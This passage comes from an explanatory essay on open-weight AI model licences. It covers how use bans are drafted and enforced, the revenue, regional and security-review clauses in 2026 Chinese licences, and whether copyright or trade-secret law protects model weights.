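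Even so, the OpenRAIL-M wording is much tighter than the 2022 sample clause against lies and propaganda. *Behavioural use licensing won't fix the negative impacts of AI* (2022) reproduces that clause at greater length. The clause also required anyone who found they were accidentally distributing such material to introduce countermeasures, including human staff, to prevent or limit it. Hobbyists could not meet that requirement, although a company might.

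### Who decides what counts as a breach

None of these documents sets up a panel or an appeals process. Under Meta's *Llama 4 Community License Agreement* (2025), Meta may end the agreement if a user breaks any term, and the courts of California have exclusive jurisdiction over disputes. In practice, Meta makes the first decision, and a user who disagrees can only ignore the decision or go to court.

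Meta also decides when to make exceptions. TechRadar reported in 2024 that Meta was offering Llama to US agencies and contractors for national security work, although its policy banned military use. Lockheed Martin, an arms manufacturer, was among the partners. Oracle was using Llama to help technicians with aircraft maintenance documents. Meta kept the ban in the Llama 4 policy the following year. Users cannot tell from the policy that some military users have permission, or what distinguishes them from those who don't.

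Developers say little publicly about such decisions. Stanford CRFM's *Acceptable Use Policies for Foundation Models* (2024) describes a 2023 survey of ten leading developers. All ten published their lists of forbidden uses, but only three disclosed how they enforced them, and only two gave users any justification when enforcing them. BigCode's guide does address why the project should decide what is appropriate. It says that people who create a model think about how others might use it and should do what they can to prevent harm. This explains why they would want to write rules, but it gives strangers no reason to accept their judgement.

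Chae and colleagues, drawing on Klyman's *Acceptable Use Policies for Foundation Models* (2024), say that private restrictions on conduct are defensible only if they are clear, predictable and proportionate, and if society broadly agrees that the conduct is wrong. The bans on exploiting children easily meet this standard. Meta's ban on military work lacks broad agreement, since many people think armies do necessary work. OpenRAIL-M's ban on disparaging others fails on both clarity and agreement, because a harsh book review disparages the book's author.

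OpenRAIL-M requires anyone who shares the model to pass on its bans as "an enforceable provision", but Kyle Mitchell, a lawyer who drafts software licences, points out in *Open RAIL-M Is More Unclear Than Scary* (2023) that it doesn't specify who can enforce them. He imagines that a company improves BigScience's model and somebody uses the result to harass him online. He cannot tell from the licence whether he or BigScience could sue the harasser, or whether the company would have to. By default, only the parties to an agreement can enforce it, which would leave out the victim. Mitchell thinks the drafters could easily have written a stronger licence, and wonders whether they wanted to prevent abuse or mainly to feel better about releasing the model.

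### Powers that developers reserve

Meta's licence has the most straightforward sanction. Once Meta ends the agreement, the user must stop using the model and delete it, though Meta depends on the user to carry out the deletion. The licence doesn't require Meta to give a warning or time to fix the breach. The sanction is the same for using the model to commit fraud as for failing to display "Built with Llama" on a website.

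OpenRAIL-M has no equivalent clause. Its copyright licence is "perpetual" and "irrevocable", but also "subject to the terms and conditions" of the document, so it can be read in two ways. Either a harasser never had permission to use the model for harassment, or he keeps his permission and has only broken a promise. BigCode's adaptation, the licence agreement for StarCoder, settles the point in favour of the first reading by making obedience to the bans "a condition to the grants".

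BigScience reserved the right to restrict forbidden uses "remotely or otherwise", to update the model electronically, and to modify its output. These powers have little practical effect once someone has downloaded the weights. BigCode's guide states that its model has "no built-in mechanism" for remote restriction, though a company that hosts the model can cancel a customer's access key.

The same clause requires users to make "reasonable efforts to use the latest version". This could help spread safety fixes, but a researcher repeating an old experiment needs the old weights, and a firm that has fine-tuned one version would have to fine-tune the next one too. A developer could also use the duty to move people onto a model that refuses more requests, which they did not agree to when they downloaded the first one. BigCode removed the duty from an interim licence, *CodeML OpenRAIL-M 0.1*, and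 left it out of the final licence.

OpenRAIL-M's bans are part of the licence document, so a user who keeps a copy knows what they are. Meta's licence instead refers to a policy on Meta's website, and that policy gives the location of "the most recent copy". Neither document specifies whether somebody who downloaded Llama 4 in April 2025 must follow the policy as it stood then or as Meta later changes it. A careful company would have to assume that later changes apply and keep checking for them.

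### Whether vagueness makes the bans unenforceable

Kate Downing, an open-source software lawyer, argued on her blog in 2023 that some RAIL restrictions were probably too vague for a court to enforce. She also said they might be a misuse of copyright. For the rest of the post, she assumed that courts would enforce them, and suggested two ways to fix gaps in the licences' enforcement provisions.

In *Where is the rule that makes vague license rules legal no-ops?*, Mitchell (2023) quotes Downing's argument and replies that US contract law has no rule that deprives vague terms of legal effect. Courts do strike down vague criminal laws, because the state imposes those on everyone and can imprison people under them. They also demand precision in land deeds, which people may need to interpret a century later. Judges are more tolerant of unclear terms in contracts, because people choose to enter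 them. They try to work out what a term means from its wording and context, often consult dictionaries, and occasionally, as a last resort, read it against the side that drafted it.

A court can declare a whole contract void if it is so indefinite that the parties may not have reached a deal. Mitchell notes that this would be bad for the user, who would then have no licence. If the developer holds a copyright in the weights, a harasser who persuaded a court that the agreement was meaningless would lose his permission to use the model.

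Mitchell also cites the behaviour of large companies as evidence that vague terms have force. Douglas Crockford, who wrote the JSON licence's "Good, not Evil" term, recalls that IBM repeatedly asked him for waivers. Many companies put similarly broad terms in their own contracts so that they can cite them when they expel a customer. In Mitchell's view, a broadly worded ban has "splash damage", meaning that cautious people stay well away from anything it might cover because finding the line would cost too much.

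His legal argument seems stronger, at least about contracts. The campaign leaflet would be a hard case, but judges regularly decide harder questions about meaning. However, his evidence concerns companies with lawyers and something to lose. A scammer who downloads a model anonymously has no reason to ask for a waiver. Vague bans will therefore probably most affect the people least likely to do harm, such as a hospital that avoids a model because it can't tell whether summarising patient notes counts as medical advice. Downing's worry is still a good reason to write clearer terms, even if courts would enforce the present ones.

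The standard wording McDuff and colleagues propose might help. One developer they interviewed had left existing licence wording alone because users would find it hard to tell "license A and B" apart. Under the proposal, every licence would contain a core set of bans. Developers could add optional bans, grouped by subject, such as privacy or health, and icons at the top of the licence would show which subjects it covered. The RAIL Initiative has since released a working licence generator, which also offers a research-only version.

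If thousands of models used the same ban on false information, a single court decision or a good set of worked examples would clarify it for all of them, and a company's lawyers would need to study it only once. But standard wording can be vague too, and then every licence that uses it has the same fault. Mitchell observes that people still argue over what version 2 of the GPL covers, though the GPL is about as standard as a software licence can be. BigCode's drafters note that a generic restriction is hard to interpret, while a narrow one misses harmful uses that nobody thought of. A menu of standard clauses doesn't remove this difficulty. Some of the vagueness in these lists is an attempt to cover unforeseen uses.

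### Use policies beside permissive licences

Some developers publish a list of forbidden uses but release the weights under a standard open-source licence. Alibaba, for example, releases most of its Qwen models under Apache 2.0 and a few under MIT, while a usage policy on the Qwen website bans various harmful and high-risk uses.

Suppose Northfield had done the same with Finch. Apache 2.0 lets anyone who receives the weights use, modify and share them for any purpose. Its conditions for redistribution include providing a copy of the licence and marking changed files, but not avoiding harassment. Northfield would therefore have already permitted Dan to use Finch to write his messages. The policy on Northfield's website couldn't narrow that permission, because the licence doesn't mention the policy.

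The policy could still bind Dan as a separate promise if he had agreed to it, but none of Dan, Quill and Mara had to visit Northfield's website. Chae and colleagues conclude that Apache 2.0 leaves "no doctrinal room" for use limits, and that the licence often overrides a policy published alongside it. They consider Qwen's policy especially weak because neither the licences nor the model cards (the description pages that accompany the files) refer to it.

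Meta avoids this problem by using its own licence and incorporating the use policy by reference, as in the *Llama 3.2 Community License*. Chae and colleagues propose a similar change to Apache 2.0. They would attach the use policy as an exhibit and extend the grant beyond copyright to other rights a developer might hold. The modified licence would keep much of Apache's text, but the Open Source Initiative would not accept it as an open-source licence, and developers who chose Apache for its familiar terms would lose that advantage.

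Users sometimes face several sets of terms. One NVIDIA model page puts the model under the company's own open model licence and lists Apache 2.0, the Gemma Terms of Use and the Gemma Prohibited Use Policy as additional information. Apache 2.0 allows using the model to produce sexually explicit fiction, but the Gemma policy probably prohibits it. The notice doesn't specify which terms prevail.

A policy without legal force can still be of some use. Honest users can learn from it what the developer considers dangerous, and a repository or hosting provider may take it into account when deciding whether to remove something. Chae and colleagues hope that such policies can shape what a community expects of its members. Those expectations are not legally binding, however, so a developer who wants to be able to sue needs to put the ban in the licence.

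### How common the bans are, and Google's retreat

In January 2024, RAIL licences covered 24% of the models on Hugging Face that stated a licence. Two years later, Chae and colleagues found a use policy on 106 of the 500 most-downloaded models, or 21.2%. The two counts are not comparable, so they do not show that use restrictions declined.

McDuff and colleagues counted every model with a stated licence, more than 174,000, including the many variants of Stable Diffusion. Chae and colleagues looked only at the most popular models, including the 15% that stated no licence. The two groups also counted different restrictions. For the 2024 figure, McDuff and colleagues included only RAIL licences. They listed another 3,566 models under the Llama 2 licence separately, although that licence also bans harmful uses. The 2026 figure covers any use policy, whether from Meta, Google, DeepSeek or a RAIL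 licence.

The 2026 figure of 21.2% also depends heavily on whether Qwen's use policy is counted. Qwen made up 19.2% of the sample, but Chae and colleagues left out its policy because the model pages don't refer to it. Including it would have raised the share of models with a use policy to about 40%. The lower figure is the better measure of enforceable bans, though it includes the Gemma models, whose developer has since changed its approach.

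Google released Gemma 4 under Apache 2.0 in April 2026. Earlier Gemma models had come under Google's own terms, and by then people had downloaded them more than 400 million times and made over 100,000 variants. Google's *Gemma 4* (2026) gives three reasons for the change: autonomy, because developers could build on the model "however they see fit"; control, because they could run it privately on their own machines; and clarity, because they would not have to "navigate prescriptive terms of service".

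Only the first and last of these have much to do with the licence, since people could already run earlier Gemma models privately. The announcement doesn't discuss misuse. Google doesn't claim that the old bans had failed, or that Gemma 4 is safe enough to do without them. The announcement's emphasis on clarity fits Mitchell's account of how vague terms put off the cautious businesses that a company most wants as users. A developer that competes with Qwen for those businesses has a commercial reason to offer terms their lawyers already know.

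Google still applies its Prohibited Use Policy to people who use Gemma 4 through its API, but no longer to those who download the weights, according to a reply to Dawid_M's *GEMMA API. Important question* on Google's developer forum. Google can cut off a user's access to the API, but it can't control downloaded copies.

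## Clauses on revenue, region and security review

Meta also switched to Apache 2.0 in 2026, but several leading Chinese developers replaced permissive licences with their own terms (Brand and Lambert, 2026, *Latest open artifacts (#24)*). Most of the new clauses concern who the user is. A company may need permission because it earns too much, sells a certain kind of service or operates in a certain country, even if it does nothing harmful with the model.

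### Meta's user threshold and the bans on training rivals

Meta added a size limit to its Llama licences in 2023. Under the Llama 4 licence, a company needs separate permission if its products and those of its affiliates had more than 700 million monthly users in total in the month before the model's release. Meta may refuse permission "in its sole discretion". The test applies only at the release date, so a company that passes 700 million users a year later keeps its rights. Very few companies are that large, and some of them, such as Google, compete with Meta. Alibaba Cloud's *Qwen LICENSE AGREEMENT*, which covered some earlier Qwen models, set its limit at 100 million monthly users.

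The ban on training rival models, which Meta lifted with Llama 3.1, applied to everyone, from graduate students to Google. Since then, people have been free to train other models on Llama's outputs, but if they distribute such a model, its name must begin with "Llama".

Disputes over training on a rival's outputs now mostly concern hosted models. In July 2026 Michael Kratsios, the White House's science and technology director, accused the Chinese company Moonshot AI of distilling Anthropic's Fable to develop its Kimi K3 model, according to China Money Network's *Moonshot AI Reportedly in Talks to Enter U.S. Big Three Cloud Platforms* (2026). Moonshot denied that K3's performance came from distillation. Willison (2026), a programmer who reviews new models on his blog, discusses the analyst Ben Thompson's proposal that US law forbid terms of service that ban distillation. Thompson argues that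 companies can hardly prevent distillation because it only involves querying an API. A developer of open weights would find prevention even harder because it never sees the queries. It is also uncertain whether courts would enforce a ban designed to hold back competitors.

### Revenue thresholds in the 2026 licences

The licence on Moonshot AI's download page, *Kimi-K3*, lets anyone use, modify, share and sell the model free of charge. However, some companies need a separate agreement with Moonshot before they use K3 for any commercial purpose. The requirement applies if a company or one of its affiliates runs a "Model as a Service" business and the group's total revenue exceeds $20 million over any twelve consecutive months.

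The licence defines such a business as one that lets others use or fine-tune a language model with "meaningful control" over the inputs, parameters or training data. It excludes products that only embed the model in specific features, and services that only relay requests to models that other companies host. A writing app like Quill's, from the Finch example, would probably fall outside the definition. A general chat service is harder to classify, because its customers can type whatever they like.

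Another clause requires products with more than 100 million monthly users, or more than $20 million in monthly revenue, to display the name "Kimi K3" prominently. Moonshot has imposed a similar requirement since Kimi K2 in 2025, and the coding company Cursor's use of Kimi K2.5 led to a dispute over that requirement. Neither clause applies to internal use or to people who use K3 through Moonshot or its certified partners. But the license's definition of internal use excludes making the model's outputs available to third parties, so a bank that has K3 draft letters to its customers is not using it internally.

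The revenue test is based on a company's total revenue, regardless of how much comes from K3. Huxiu's *开源模型们不想让所有人都免费使用了* (2026), a Chinese-language comparison of the new licences, gives the example of a start-up that earns $19 million a year entirely from selling access to models. The start-up needs no agreement, whereas a cloud company with $10 billion in revenue might need one as soon as it starts to offer K3.

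Interconnected, a technology blog, calls the threshold "comically low" because almost every cloud platform that resells models exceeds it. This seems truer of the United States than of China. Huxiu reports that SiliconFlow, China's largest independent seller of model access, had revenue of only about $7.7 million in 2025. In China, the clause therefore mainly affects the big platforms, such as Alibaba Cloud.

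Moonshot's reason for the clause is understandable. It needs other companies to host K3, but under a permissive licence they could keep all the income. Few customers can run a model with 2.8 trillion parameters themselves, and Moonshot had to pause new sign-ups after the launch because it lacked the computing power to serve everyone. Huxiu compares the clause with licence changes that the software companies MongoDB, Elastic and HashiCorp have made since 2018, after cloud providers began selling hosted versions of their open-source products.

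Huxiu also compares these licences to the one for Unreal Engine, a toolkit for making video games, which is free until a game's revenue passes a threshold. But K3's licence doesn't state what a company must pay above its threshold. A growing hosting provider could therefore build a business on K3 and have to negotiate after its customers already depend on the model.

Alibaba's licence for Qwen3.8-Max, its largest open-weight model, has a higher threshold but covers more kinds of business. eWeek's *Alibaba Releases Qwen3.8-27B Under Apache 2.0 as Max Model Adds Licensing Limits* puts the threshold at $50 million over any twelve consecutive months. It applies to companies that sell access to models or an "AI work assistant". Huxiu says the second category mainly means coding and office software, and that the licence lists Alibaba's own Qoder and QwenWork as examples. Translation and shopping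 tools are exempt.

Alibaba licenses its other models differently. The much smaller Qwen3.8-27B is under Apache 2.0. The license for Qwen3.8-Flash-Next, an experimental model from late August 2026, has no revenue threshold, so a company of any size that sells model access or a work assistant needs permission before using the model commercially.

MiniMax changed its approach within two months. Its licence for M2.7, from April 2026, required companies of any size to get authorisation for commercial use. BestHub reports that the licence counted paid products, commercial API use and deployment of modified versions as commercial use, and that users argued over whether it also covered programmers who ran M2.7 on their own machines to write code. Ollama, a company that helps people run open-weight models, obtained a commercial licence before offering M2.7 as a cloud service.

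The licence for MiniMax M3 is looser. If a product earns no more than $20 million a year, its maker only has to label it "Built with MiniMax M3" and send MiniMax a single notice. Above that level, the maker needs authorisation. Unlike Moonshot and Alibaba, MiniMax counts only that product's revenue. Huxiu reports that users welcomed the change, though some developers still found the definition of commercial use vague.

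Some Western companies also use non-standard licences, as Mistral does for Large 4. Amazon (2026) describes Ergo, a coding model it released on 1 December, as "fully open-weights", but the weights come under Amazon's own licence. KIberblick's *Amazon Ergo* (2026) calls that licence more generous than its name suggests, but not open source.

### Four companies under four licences

Suppose four companies want to use these models. A start-up earns $19 million a year, all from hosting the model. A cloud company with revenue of $200 billion is launching a service to host the model, and the service will earn $5 million in its first year. A bank runs the model on its own servers, only for its staff, and has no affiliate that sells access to models. A software firm earns $60 million a year from a coding assistant built on the model, but doesn't sell access to the model itself.

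| Company | Kimi K3 | Qwen3.8-Max | MiniMax M3 | GLM-5.3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start-up, $19 million from hosting | Free | Free | Label and notice | Free |
| Cloud giant launching a hosting service | Separate agreement | Separate licence | Label and notice until the service earns over $20 million | Security review |
| Bank, internal use only | Free | Free | Probably free, but "commercial use" is unclear | Free |
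| Coding-tool firm, $60 million | Free | Separate licence | Authorisation | Free |

The differences come mostly from what each developer counts. MiniMax asks more of the coding-tool firm than of the cloud giant because the giant's new service is still small. Moonshot asks more of the giant because it counts the giant's total revenue and doesn't regard a coding assistant as a hosting business. If the start-up earned another $2 million, it would need Moonshot's agreement and MiniMax's authorisation, but still nothing from Alibaba.

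Companies can avoid these questions by choosing a model under a permissive licence. Forkast suggests that custom terms have held back downloads of Kimi K3, which stood at 2.78 million, compared with 4.65 million for DeepSeek V4-Flash under the MIT licence. But its own figures make this hard to establish, because GLM-5.3-Flash, also under the MIT licence, had 441,000 downloads. Size, quality and release date also affect downloads.

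A developer can make money from an open-weight model without a revenue clause. In August 2026 DeepSeek released new V4-Pro weights under the MIT licence and, on the same day, raised its peak price for the model's output from 6 to 27 yuan per million tokens, the units of text that models process. DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, reportedly told investors that other companies could not match its costs. If he is right, DeepSeek can let anyone host its models and still keep many customers, although Huxiu points out that the higher price leaves more room for competitors.

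### Regional exclusions

MiniMax's licence for H3, a video-generation model, excludes the United States, the European Union, the United Kingdom and South Korea. Huxiu reports that Ryan Lee, who had pushed for M2.7's release, attributed the US exclusion to a lawsuit in which Hollywood studios accuse MiniMax of infringing their copyright through generated videos. It also reports that MiniMax said it had excluded the other places because their regulations were still changing. Organisations there can apply for separate permission if they commit to compliance measures.

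Meta had already used a similar clause. Under its Llama 4 policy, people who live in the EU and companies with their main place of business there get no rights to the multimodal models, which can process images as well as text. They may still use products that others build with those models.

These clauses seem to protect the developer more than the public. A fake film clip can harm a studio in the same way whether it was generated in Texas or Thailand, and Americans can watch it either way. The exclusion may help MiniMax argue that it doesn't offer H3 in the United States, but it can't change how the company trained the model. It also doesn't stop a person in Lyon from getting the weights from someone outside the EU.

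### GLM-5.3 and the security review

Z.ai, the Chinese company also called Zhipu, announced GLM-5.3 on 14 August 2026 but at first offered it only through its own subscription service. SiliconANGLE's *Z.ai debuts GLM-5.3 with long-horizon coding, cybersecurity upgrades* (2026) reported that Z.ai would release the weights within two weeks. It also reported that the model had already found more than 2,400 vulnerabilities in 269 software projects. KIberblick's *GLM-5.3* (2026) explains that the model had become better at finding vulnerabilities than Z.ai had planned, and that the company wanted to strengthen its safeguards before releasing the weights.

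Z.ai's model card, *GLM-5.3*, acknowledges that this ability "developed faster than we expected". On ExploitBench, which tests whether a model can exploit software flaws, GLM-5.3 scored 54.4, compared with 24.4 for GLM-5.2. Both models have the same base, so the whole improvement came from later training. Anthropic's security researchers, quoted by Willison, found that GLM-5.3 took full control of a program's execution in 4% of trials, while Anthropic's own Claude Mythos Preview did so in 6% and GLM-5.2 in none.

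Vetted security partners evaluated the model during the delay, according to *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains*. ChinaTechNews' *China's Z.ai Claims GLM-5.3 Rivals Anthropic's Mythos 5 in Cyber Defence* (2026) lists three kinds of protection that Z.ai added: systems that screen risky requests, systems that monitor the model's work, and training to refuse malicious tasks. Only the training is part of the weights, and users can undo it. Someone who downloads the weights can leave out the screening and monitoring.

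Z.ai released the weights on 25 August, according to *GLM-5.3*, an analysis by the Italian technology company noze, or on 28 August, according to KIberblick. A researcher at Concordia AI, a safety consultancy in Beijing, knew of no earlier case in which a Chinese developer had publicly justified such a delay on safety grounds. KIberblick adds that outsiders can't judge what the delay achieved.

GLM-5.2 had an MIT licence. GLM-5.3's licence is nearly the same, but adds a clause, which Brand and Lambert reproduce, for companies that sell access to models or have an affiliate that does. Such a company must pass Z.ai's security review before it makes any commercial use of GLM-5.3 if "the aggregate revenue of the Licensee and its affiliates" exceeds $10 billion over any twelve consecutive months. Because the threshold applies to the whole group's revenue, a retailer with a small hosting subsidiary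 could exceed it. The English text doesn't define "affiliates", but Chinese law defines the term used in the Chinese version.

This clause has a plausible safety reason. A large cloud company could give a huge number of customers access to a model that is good at hacking, all at once, and a review might check whether the company verifies those customers and screens their requests. The clause also doesn't mention payment. Its threshold is 500 times Moonshot's, so it doesn't apply to the independent hosting providers that compete with Z.ai for customers.

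But the clause covers the wrong companies if its purpose is to prevent attacks. Criminals can use a small hosting provider that never has to pass the review, or run the model themselves if they have the hardware for it; KIberblick puts the most compressed version at 217 gigabytes. The largest cloud companies probably have better security teams than the small providers or Z.ai, yet they would have to pass the review even to use GLM-5.3 for something harmless, such as writing product descriptions for an online shop. The licence doesn't list what the review examines, and Z.ai may "reasonably" determine its scope and method.

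The commercial explanation fits the choice of companies better. Z.ai's clause closely follows the wording of Moonshot's, with a security review in place of the separate agreement. Both clauses let the developer make the biggest cloud companies negotiate. Z.ai may have had both motives, but the two-week delay is better evidence of its concern about safety than the clause is, because the delay postponed access to the weights for everyone, including people who would ignore a licence. In November 2026 Z.ai announced GLM-5.4 and again held back the weights until it had completed what it called "necessary safety hardening".

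Moonshot dealt with the same risk by changing the model. *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the company removed hacking data before releasing the weights. The release came in early November, according to TechNode's *Moonshot AI releases Kimi K3.1 Pro model weights* (2026). A user could try to restore the missing skills with further training, but that takes more effort than ignoring a license clause.

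### Moonshot's talks with the cloud companies

Moonshot soon tried to make money from the K3 clause. Reuters' *Exclusive-China’s Moonshot in talks with Microsoft, Amazon, Google over K3 revenue sharing* (2026) reported on 26 August that the company was negotiating with Microsoft, Amazon and Google. According to people familiar with the talks, it wanted up to 30% of the revenue from K3-related services on their cloud platforms. The talks were at an early stage, and the parties had not agreed on how to split the revenue, who could access data, or how to audit the number of tokens customers used. Global Times' *US cloud giants in talks to host China's Kimi K3* (2026) still described the deals as under discussion on 1 September, and none of the three companies seems to have announced an agreement since.

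Moonshot had more success with smaller companies. Chinasoft International, a Chinese IT services provider, disclosed a revenue-sharing agreement in July. The chief executive of DigitalOcean, a US cloud company, confirmed a commercial agreement but not its terms. When Moonshot released K3's weights on 27 July, seven providers were already offering the model through OpenRouter, a service that directs requests to different hosts. Willison noted that most of them charged the same prices as Moonshot.

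These companies are much easier to reach than someone like Dan in the Finch example. A cloud provider has to advertise the models it hosts to sell access to them, so Moonshot can easily find out who offers K3. Moonshot can also identify a provider's owners and, if the provider publishes accounts, look up its revenue. A provider that wants early access to the next Kimi model has another reason to stay on good terms with Moonshot. But Moonshot can't see how much each provider's customers use K3, so the parties need to agree on audits.

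Large companies also have more power to refuse. Microsoft, Amazon and Google can host DeepSeek's models under the MIT licence without asking permission, and Google and Amazon also sell their own models. Moonshot is preparing to list its shares in Hong Kong and depends on the big cloud platforms to reach most business customers. A deal well below 30%, or no deal, would not be surprising.

Even a signed agreement would not prove that the licence clause is legally enforceable. DigitalOcean's chief executive said his company was paying for help running K3 efficiently and for early access to future models. A cloud provider might buy those services even if it thought Moonshot had no right to restrict the weights. Huxiu concludes that the new licences have so far created an opening for negotiation but are not a proven source of revenue.

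The need for a contract also makes Moonshot easier for the US government to regulate. In July the Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, threatened to put the company on a sanctions list. Interconnected cites an argument by Peter Harrell, a former Biden administration official, that downloading open weights may count as an exempt transfer of information, which the government might not be able to prohibit. But a US cloud company that signs a revenue-sharing agreement with Moonshot is clearly doing business with it, and sanctions could stop that.

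## What rights a developer has in model weights

Moonshot can charge cloud companies for permission to host Kimi K3 only if they need its permission. But by mid-2026, no US court had directly held that copyright protects model weights, according to Chambers' guide for lawyers, *AI & Intellectual Property 2026* (2026). The guide describes weights as unlikely to qualify, and Chae and colleagues agree. Courts have had few chances to decide because developers have rarely sued to enforce their terms.

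### The argument against copyright in weights

US copyright law requires a human author. The computer scientist Stephen Thaler tried to register a picture that he said a machine had created by itself, and the Copyright Office refused. The New York State Bar Association's *Assessing Human Authorship in AI-Generated Works* reports that an appeals court upheld the refusal, holding that a work must be "authored in the first instance by a human being". The Supreme Court declined to review the case. The case doesn't settle whether model weights meet this requirement, because Thaler claimed no human contribution to the picture, whereas a developer would point to months of work by a large team.

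Under the Copyright Office's 2023 guidance, a person contributes enough to a work for copyright only if they had "creative control" over it and "actually formed" its expressive elements. Someone who asks a chatbot for a poem about copyright law in the style of Shakespeare doesn't meet this standard, because the chatbot determines the rhymes and the words. The Office compares such a user to a client instructing a commissioned artist.

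Henderson and Lemley apply the same test to training. Suppose Northfield's engineers choose the text Finch will learn from, the model's size and the training method. The training program then adjusts billions of numbers, and nobody at Northfield decides that one of them should be 0.1 instead of 1.2. Henderson and Lemley give the example of researchers who want a model to express a particular political view. The researchers collect texts that express that view and train the model until its answers express it too. They influence what the model tends to say, but the training program sets every number. Henderson and Lemley consider this at least as remote from authorship as writing a prompt.

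Their second argument is that weights are functional. A file of weights has no purpose other than to make a computer turn inputs into outputs. The US Copyright Act excludes any "procedure, process, system, method of operation" from protection, whatever form it takes, and courts have applied this rule to software for decades. In *Computer Associates v. Altai* (1992), for instance, an appeals court refused to protect elements of a program that were necessarily incidental to its function.

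Under a similar rule in European law, an expression isn't original if a technical function dictates its form. *Are AI models' weights protected databases?*, a post on Wolters Kluwer's copyright blog, points out that a weight can only be expressed as a number, and describes this objection as harder to overcome than the one about authorship.

A model's function doesn't seem to dictate the exact numbers in the whole weight file, because a developer who trained the same model twice from different random starting numbers would get two different files that did much the same job. A developer who uses this to answer the functionality objection still has to show human authorship, because no person chose between the two sets of numbers.

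The cost of training doesn't help a developer claim copyright in model weights. In *Feist v. Rural* (1991), the US Supreme Court held that a telephone directory lacked the creativity that copyright requires, however much work it had taken to compile. The EU's Court of Justice has also held that labour and investment alone are not enough for copyright in a database.

Developers have an even weaker claim to their models' outputs, since the person who writes a prompt shapes the output more directly than the company that trained the model. In their terms, Google claims no rights in the outputs of its Gemma models, and Anthropic gives its users whatever rights it has in outputs, "if any".

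### The case for protection

A developer claiming copyright in model weights could compare itself to a photographer. A camera records light automatically, yet in *Burrow-Giles v. Sarony* (1884) the US Supreme Court upheld the copyright in a portrait of Oscar Wilde because the photographer had arranged the pose, costume and lighting. Developers also decide how much poetry and how much computer code a model is trained on, write sample answers for it to imitate, and pick one of several trained versions to release.

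Some legal systems might accept this argument. Chambers' chapter on the EU says that protection for weights depends on whether they reflect human creative choices. It considers copyright doubtful but notes that the Court of Justice has not ruled on the point. Chinese courts have been more willing to recognize authorship of AI-generated images. WIPO's *The AI and IP landscape*, from the UN agency for intellectual property, reports that the Beijing Internet Court decided in 2023 that a person who prompted an image was its author. A court in Changshu reached a similar decision in 2025. If writing a few prompts can make someone an image's author, planning a long training run might make a developer the weights' author.

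But a photographer can look through the viewfinder before taking the picture, and anyone can see the pose in the result. Northfield's engineers can't predict the value of any weight, and nobody can find their choices by reading the weights. Those choices do affect how Finch behaves, perhaps making it wittier or more cautious than other models, but copyright doesn't protect a program's behaviour. A rival may write its own program that does the same thing.

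The comparison would work better if people set some of the weights themselves. Henderson and Lemley acknowledge that researchers can edit a model to change particular behaviours, but such edits affect only a small part of what it does. If weights were treated the way the Copyright Office treats partly machine-made works, Northfield could claim at most the parts its engineers had edited.

Compiled software is another possible comparison. A compiler translates source code into object code, the ones and zeros that a processor executes. Few people can read object code, but US courts have protected it since *Apple v. Franklin* (1983). Weights are also unreadable numbers that control a computer. And someone who downloads Finch copies the entire file, whereas defendants in the cases about functionality usually copied only one element of a program, such as its interface.

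Henderson and Lemley reply that object code comes from a text that a human wrote, and weights don't. People do write the training code, but the weights aren't a translation of it in the way object code is a translation of source code. If Northfield ran the same training code on medical records instead of novels, it would get completely different weights.

The UK Supreme Court gave the comparison with software some support in a patent case, *Emotional Perception AI Limited v Comptroller General of Patents* (2026). It held that a neural network is a "program for a computer" because it is a set of instructions for manipulating data. IPPT's digest of the judgment, *UK Supreme Court, 11 February 2026* (2026), reports that the judges saw no justification for distinguishing in law between instructions created by a computer and those created by a human. But they were deciding whether the network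 fell under a rule that excludes computer programs "as such" from patents. That rule applies regardless of who wrote the program, whereas authorship usually decides a copyright case.

A developer could also argue that its weights are a compilation of the training data. US law protects a creative selection or arrangement of material, even when someone else owns the material. Henderson and Lemley doubt that most training datasets qualify. Developers gather them largely by automatic means, often starting with Common Crawl, an archive of web pages, and then filtering out low-quality pages. Taking everything available isn't a creative selection. A small dataset that experts assembled by hand would have a better chance.

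Even then, the copyright would cover only the dataset. For it to cover the model too, the developer would have to show that the model is "substantially similar" to the dataset, and a file of numbers is rarely similar to a collection of texts. Northfield could try to avoid this problem by training Finch to memorise a story that Northfield owned, then claiming that everyone who copies Finch copies the story. Henderson and Lemley find this technically dubious. They also doubt that a developer would want to make the argument in court, because authors who sue AI companies also argue that models contain copies of their books.

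Authors' lawsuits also raise the separate question of whether weights contain copies of other people's work. A Munich court held in November 2025 that song lyrics memorised in OpenAI's models were reproductions. In the same month the English High Court held that the weights of Stable Diffusion did not store or reproduce the works used to train it, a ruling now under appeal. Lemley and Cooper (2026), in *Probabilistic "Copies" in Generative AI Models*, expect US courts to find a copy only where the work is straightforward to extract. Whatever courts decide, the answer doesn't give a developer a copyright of its own, since copying someone else's work doesn't make the copier an author.

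The developer's position therefore looks weak in the United States and uncertain in Europe. WIPO's *Developing and protecting AI systems* states more bluntly that for neural networks "copyright only protects the code", but it is guidance for businesses and doesn't bind any court. A US developer would generally have to register its weights with the Copyright Office before suing, so the Office, which wrote the guidance on human authorship, would be the first to judge the claim.

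### The code and the name

Developers usually own copyright in the software they publish with a model, such as the inference code that runs it. If Northfield wrote that code and licensed it under the same terms as the weights, it could argue that Dan infringed its copyright by running the code to harass someone.

Quill could easily avoid this problem. Many programs can load and run published weights, and developers make their models compatible with these programs because they want people to use the models. Northfield could instead publish Finch in an unusual format that only its own software could read. Programmers would then probably work out the format and write replacement software, and Henderson and Lemley expect the law to allow this. In *Google v. Oracle* (2021), the US Supreme Court held that Google's copying of parts of a software interface to build its own platform was fair use.

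Copyright can also cover the documentation, and trade mark law can protect the model's name. Northfield might be able to stop Quill from selling an unrelated model as "Finch". A trade mark is a right to stop others from using a name in misleading ways, so Northfield couldn't use it to make Quill display the name, as Moonshot and Meta require of some of their users.

### Trade secrets before and after release

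Weights that a company keeps to itself can be a trade secret. Under similar rules in the United States, the EU and the UK, the information must be secret and have commercial value because it is secret, and its owner must take reasonable steps to keep it that way. A trade secret doesn't need an author, so it doesn't matter that a machine produced the numbers. If an employee had copied Finch before its release, Northfield could have gone to court to stop him from using or selling it.

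Northfield lost that protection when it put the file in a public repository. Chambers' UK chapter says that releasing open weights "generally destroys secrecy in the weights", and the EU chapter describes the same effect for public disclosure in general. A developer could keep the weights secret while sharing them with twenty partners under confidentiality agreements, but not while offering them to anyone with an internet connection, whatever conditions the licence contains.

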